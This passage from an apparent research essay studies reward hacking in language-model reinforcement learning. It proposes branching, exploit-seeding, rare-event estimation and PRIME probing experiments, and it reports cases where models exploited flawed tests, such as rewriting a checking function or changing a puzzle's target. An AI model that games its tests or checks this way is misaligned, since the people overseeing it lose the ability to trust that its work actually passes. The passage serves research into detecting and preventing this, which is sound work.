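Branches from a single checkpoint can't show that a run is strictly immune. Under the heavy-tailed model, each run has its own lasting hazard, and the runs that reach step 200 clean tend to have a low one. Ten branches from one such run would all stay clean for another 200 steps about 65% of the time, even though no run is immune under this model. Branching from all 12 clean runs would be better. With ten branches from each, the heavy-tailed model predicts that about four of the 12 runs would have at least one branch that hacks, and gives only a 0.5% chance that no branch does. This would take 24,000 steps,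 slightly more than continuing the 12 runs to step 2,000.

The hazard among clean runs may fall because the riskiest runs hack first or because the hazard falls within every run. Branching can also distinguish these explanations, which onset times alone can't do. Branches from one checkpoint share any lasting risk particular to that run, much as the Swedish twins shared some of their risk of breast cancer. Suppose one branch from step 200 hacks within 200 steps. Under the heavy-tailed model with lasting differences between runs, another branch from the same checkpoint has a 46% chance of doing so too. If all runs share the same falling hazard, the chance stays at 12%. Hacks concentrated in the branches of a few runs would therefore show that those runs were riskier than the rest.

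To find when a run became immune, the laboratory could also branch from steps 50, 100 and 150. Hacking would drop sharply between branches from one checkpoint and the next if the change was abrupt, and decline steadily across the checkpoints if it was gradual.

The same method could explain why some runs do hack. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, a study of evolving bacteria, distinguishes two meanings of "contingency". It can mean either an unlikely event or an event that depends on an earlier one and is quite likely once that has happened. If branches taken before step 60 of a hacking run rarely hack and branches taken after it nearly always do, then the onset of hacking depended on something the model learned around step 60. Biologists have run replays of this kind. In a long experiment with *E. coli*, one of twelve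 populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, and the bacteria in it that lacked this ability later died out. Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) replayed that population's evolution to investigate the cause of the extinction, in *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*.

Beigi and colleagues ran a related experiment with a language model. They copied one checkpoint at about step 180, when the model was already hacking in about 40% of rollouts, and trained the copies with different rewards. For one copy, they replaced the flawed tests with a complete set, and the hacking rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed tests, and hacking passed their threshold of a quarter of rollouts in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps from the starting model. A model that has hacked before can thus be close to hacking often again,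 even when it shows almost no hacking. Because they changed the reward and started from a model that already hacked, the experiment doesn't show whether a clean run can become immune.

### Seeding the exploit

A run may stay clean because the model never samples the exploit, or because sampling it doesn't make it more common. In a proposed experiment to tell these apart, the laboratory would copy a clean run at step 200 and, for perhaps 20 steps, replace a few of the model's rollouts with ones that use the exploit. It would then stop adding them and check whether the exploit becomes more common in the model's own rollouts over the next 200 steps.

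If the exploit spreads after seeding, the run had not hacked earlier because the model had not found the exploit. If the added rollouts earn reward but the exploit disappears again, training does not reinforce it, perhaps because honest solutions earn as much. Under the simple growth model described earlier, the time to onset is inversely proportional to the exploit's starting probability, so if seeding raised that probability from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, a run that would have hacked after 20,000 steps would hack after 200.

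The laboratory would have to choose the seeded rollouts carefully:

- **Problems.** Because an exploit has its largest advantage on hard problems, seeding only those would exaggerate how well it spreads. The laboratory should choose problems at random from the normal schedule.
- **Wording.** Text that the model finds very unlikely can cause unusually large updates. One way to get more natural examples is to describe the exploit in the prompt, let the model write the rollout, and remove the description before the update.
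- **Number.** Exploits in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues had earned at least 234 rewards by onset, so a few dozen seeds might fade even in a susceptible run. The laboratory should first seed runs that are known to have hacked later, using checkpoints from before their onset, and increase the number until the exploit takes off.

A run that amplifies the seeds could still be immune in practice. If the exploit's natural probability is one in a trillion, or falls quickly enough during training, the model may never sample it without seeding.

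Before starting reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned clean models on data with a few cheating solutions, which was in effect a version of this test. The models that then learned to hack had probably not discovered the exploit before. In Llama 3.1 8B, which stayed clean, training may have failed to reinforce it. But the cheating solutions were added to the starting models, not to a run that had already stayed clean, so the results can't show whether a run had become immune during training.

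Seeding can also determine which exploit a model learns. Qwen2.5-3B learned to hack without seeding, by changing the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. The seeded Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the checking function instead. These are different models, so seeding may not explain the whole difference. Still, seeding one exploit reveals little about whether the run would have discovered another.

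A model may also learn the seeded exploit without applying it more widely. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments, Qwen 3 32B rarely used new types of exploit unprompted, but when asked to look for them it found about 35%, as many as GPT-OSS 20B. A seeding test should therefore include problems without seeds, to see whether the exploit spreads to them.

### Estimating an exploit's probability before it spreads

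A laboratory can measure whether the exploit is becoming more or less likely instead of waiting for a hack. The simplest way is to sample many rollouts from saved checkpoints without training on them. A million rollouts is about as many as 3,900 training steps would produce at 256 per step. If the exploit has a probability of one in 10,000, a million rollouts should contain about 100 uses of it. If a later checkpoint gives only 50, the exploit has clearly become rarer. For an exploit ten times rarer to begin with, the counts would be about ten and five, and the difference could easily be chance.

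Deng and colleagues have sampled on this scale, but only from the starting model. Doing the same for checkpoints of clean runs would help distinguish late runs from ones that are becoming immune. If the probability of sampling the exploit holds steady or rises across checkpoints, the model will probably sample it eventually, but if the probability keeps halving, the model may never do so.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares two methods for estimating the probability of outputs too rare to sample directly. One searches for inputs that produce the rare output, and the other extrapolates from the scores the model gives to possible outputs. On small models, both beat ordinary sampling, and the search was more accurate. But these models always chose the most likely output, so outputs were rare because the inputs that produced them were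 rare. In a training run the problems are fixed, and rarity comes mostly from how the model samples its answers.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely a model is to produce a behaviour on each query in a small set, then uses the highest of these probabilities to predict how often a much larger set will contain even higher ones. The method was able to forecast behaviours that never appeared during evaluation, although fitting a lognormal curve, a common choice, led to extreme underestimates. A laboratory could use a similar method to estimate whether a few training problems are much more likely than the rest to produce an exploit. However, the forecasts are for a fixed model, and training changes the model at every step.

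EleutherAI used importance sampling for the estimate of early exploit rates mentioned earlier. This method draws examples from a source in which a rare event is common, then corrects for the difference. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of its model to exploit problems, had the copy write some reasoning, and gave the opening words to the original model to continue. The estimated exploit rate is the average of

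E × p(y)/q(y),

where E is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the probability that the original model would write the opening y, and q(y) is the probability that the copy would. If the copy writes an opening once in 100 attempts and the original would do so once in a million, each exploit that follows counts as one ten-thousandth of an exploit.

The estimates were far too low early in training, as the selected checkpoints in the table show.

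| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The estimate fell a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the measured rate rose. Later, the estimate exceeded 100%, which is impossible for a rate. A few attempts with very large weights can dominate the average, so a lab can't use a very low estimate to show that a run is safe.

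The trend for each type of exploit was more useful. EleutherAI tried to predict from the first few checkpoints which types would exceed a 10% exploit rate later in training. The slope of the estimates ranked all six that did above all ten that did not, but eight of those ten came from models that EleutherAI had not trained on exploits, which made them easy to identify. When another language model, Claude, wrote the openings, the ranking was little better than chance. All the training was also supervised, whereas a test relevant to clean runs would need reinforcement learning runs that use the same recipe, some of which hack and some of which don't.

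### Asking the model about the exploit

Beigi and colleagues developed PRIME (proxy reward internalization and mechanistic exploitation), a measure that does not require the model to produce an exploit. In a June 2026 study, they trained models on programming problems whose tests had three known flaws. At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones. They asked the model whether each program solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass without being correct. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of programs for which all three answers scored at least 4.

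In the main runs, the score passed 0.35 at about step 124, some 40 steps before sustained hacking began. It was about 0.15 more than 60 steps before hacking began, and about 0.55 some 20 steps before.

The PRIME score also helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hacking rate could. In a comparison of 200 checkpoints from before onset, those with a hacking rate below 5% averaged 37% 20 steps later if their score was high and 5% if it was low. Two runs with little hacking at step 200 could therefore differ greatly in how much they hack later.

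However, a high score does not mean that a run is about to hack. In the copy that the researchers trained with complete tests, the score stayed at about 0.73 while hacking fell to 3%. The model could still explain the exploits but gained nothing by using them. The study also does not show what the score looks like in a run that never hacks when other runs of the same recipe do. The nearest case is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that ended with a score of 0.10 and a hacking rate of 8%, but it differs from the main runs in size as well as outcome. The researchers also chose the programs knowing which flaws the tests had, so the score could miss an exploit they had not anticipated.

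The laboratory could measure the PRIME score of its 12 clean runs at step 200 and then continue them to step 2,000. If the runs that hacked later had higher scores at step 200, the score would help to identify late runs in future experiments. No one appears to have tested this. Because the score leads hacking by about 40 steps, a low score at step 200 is probably much better evidence about step 240 than about step 2,000.
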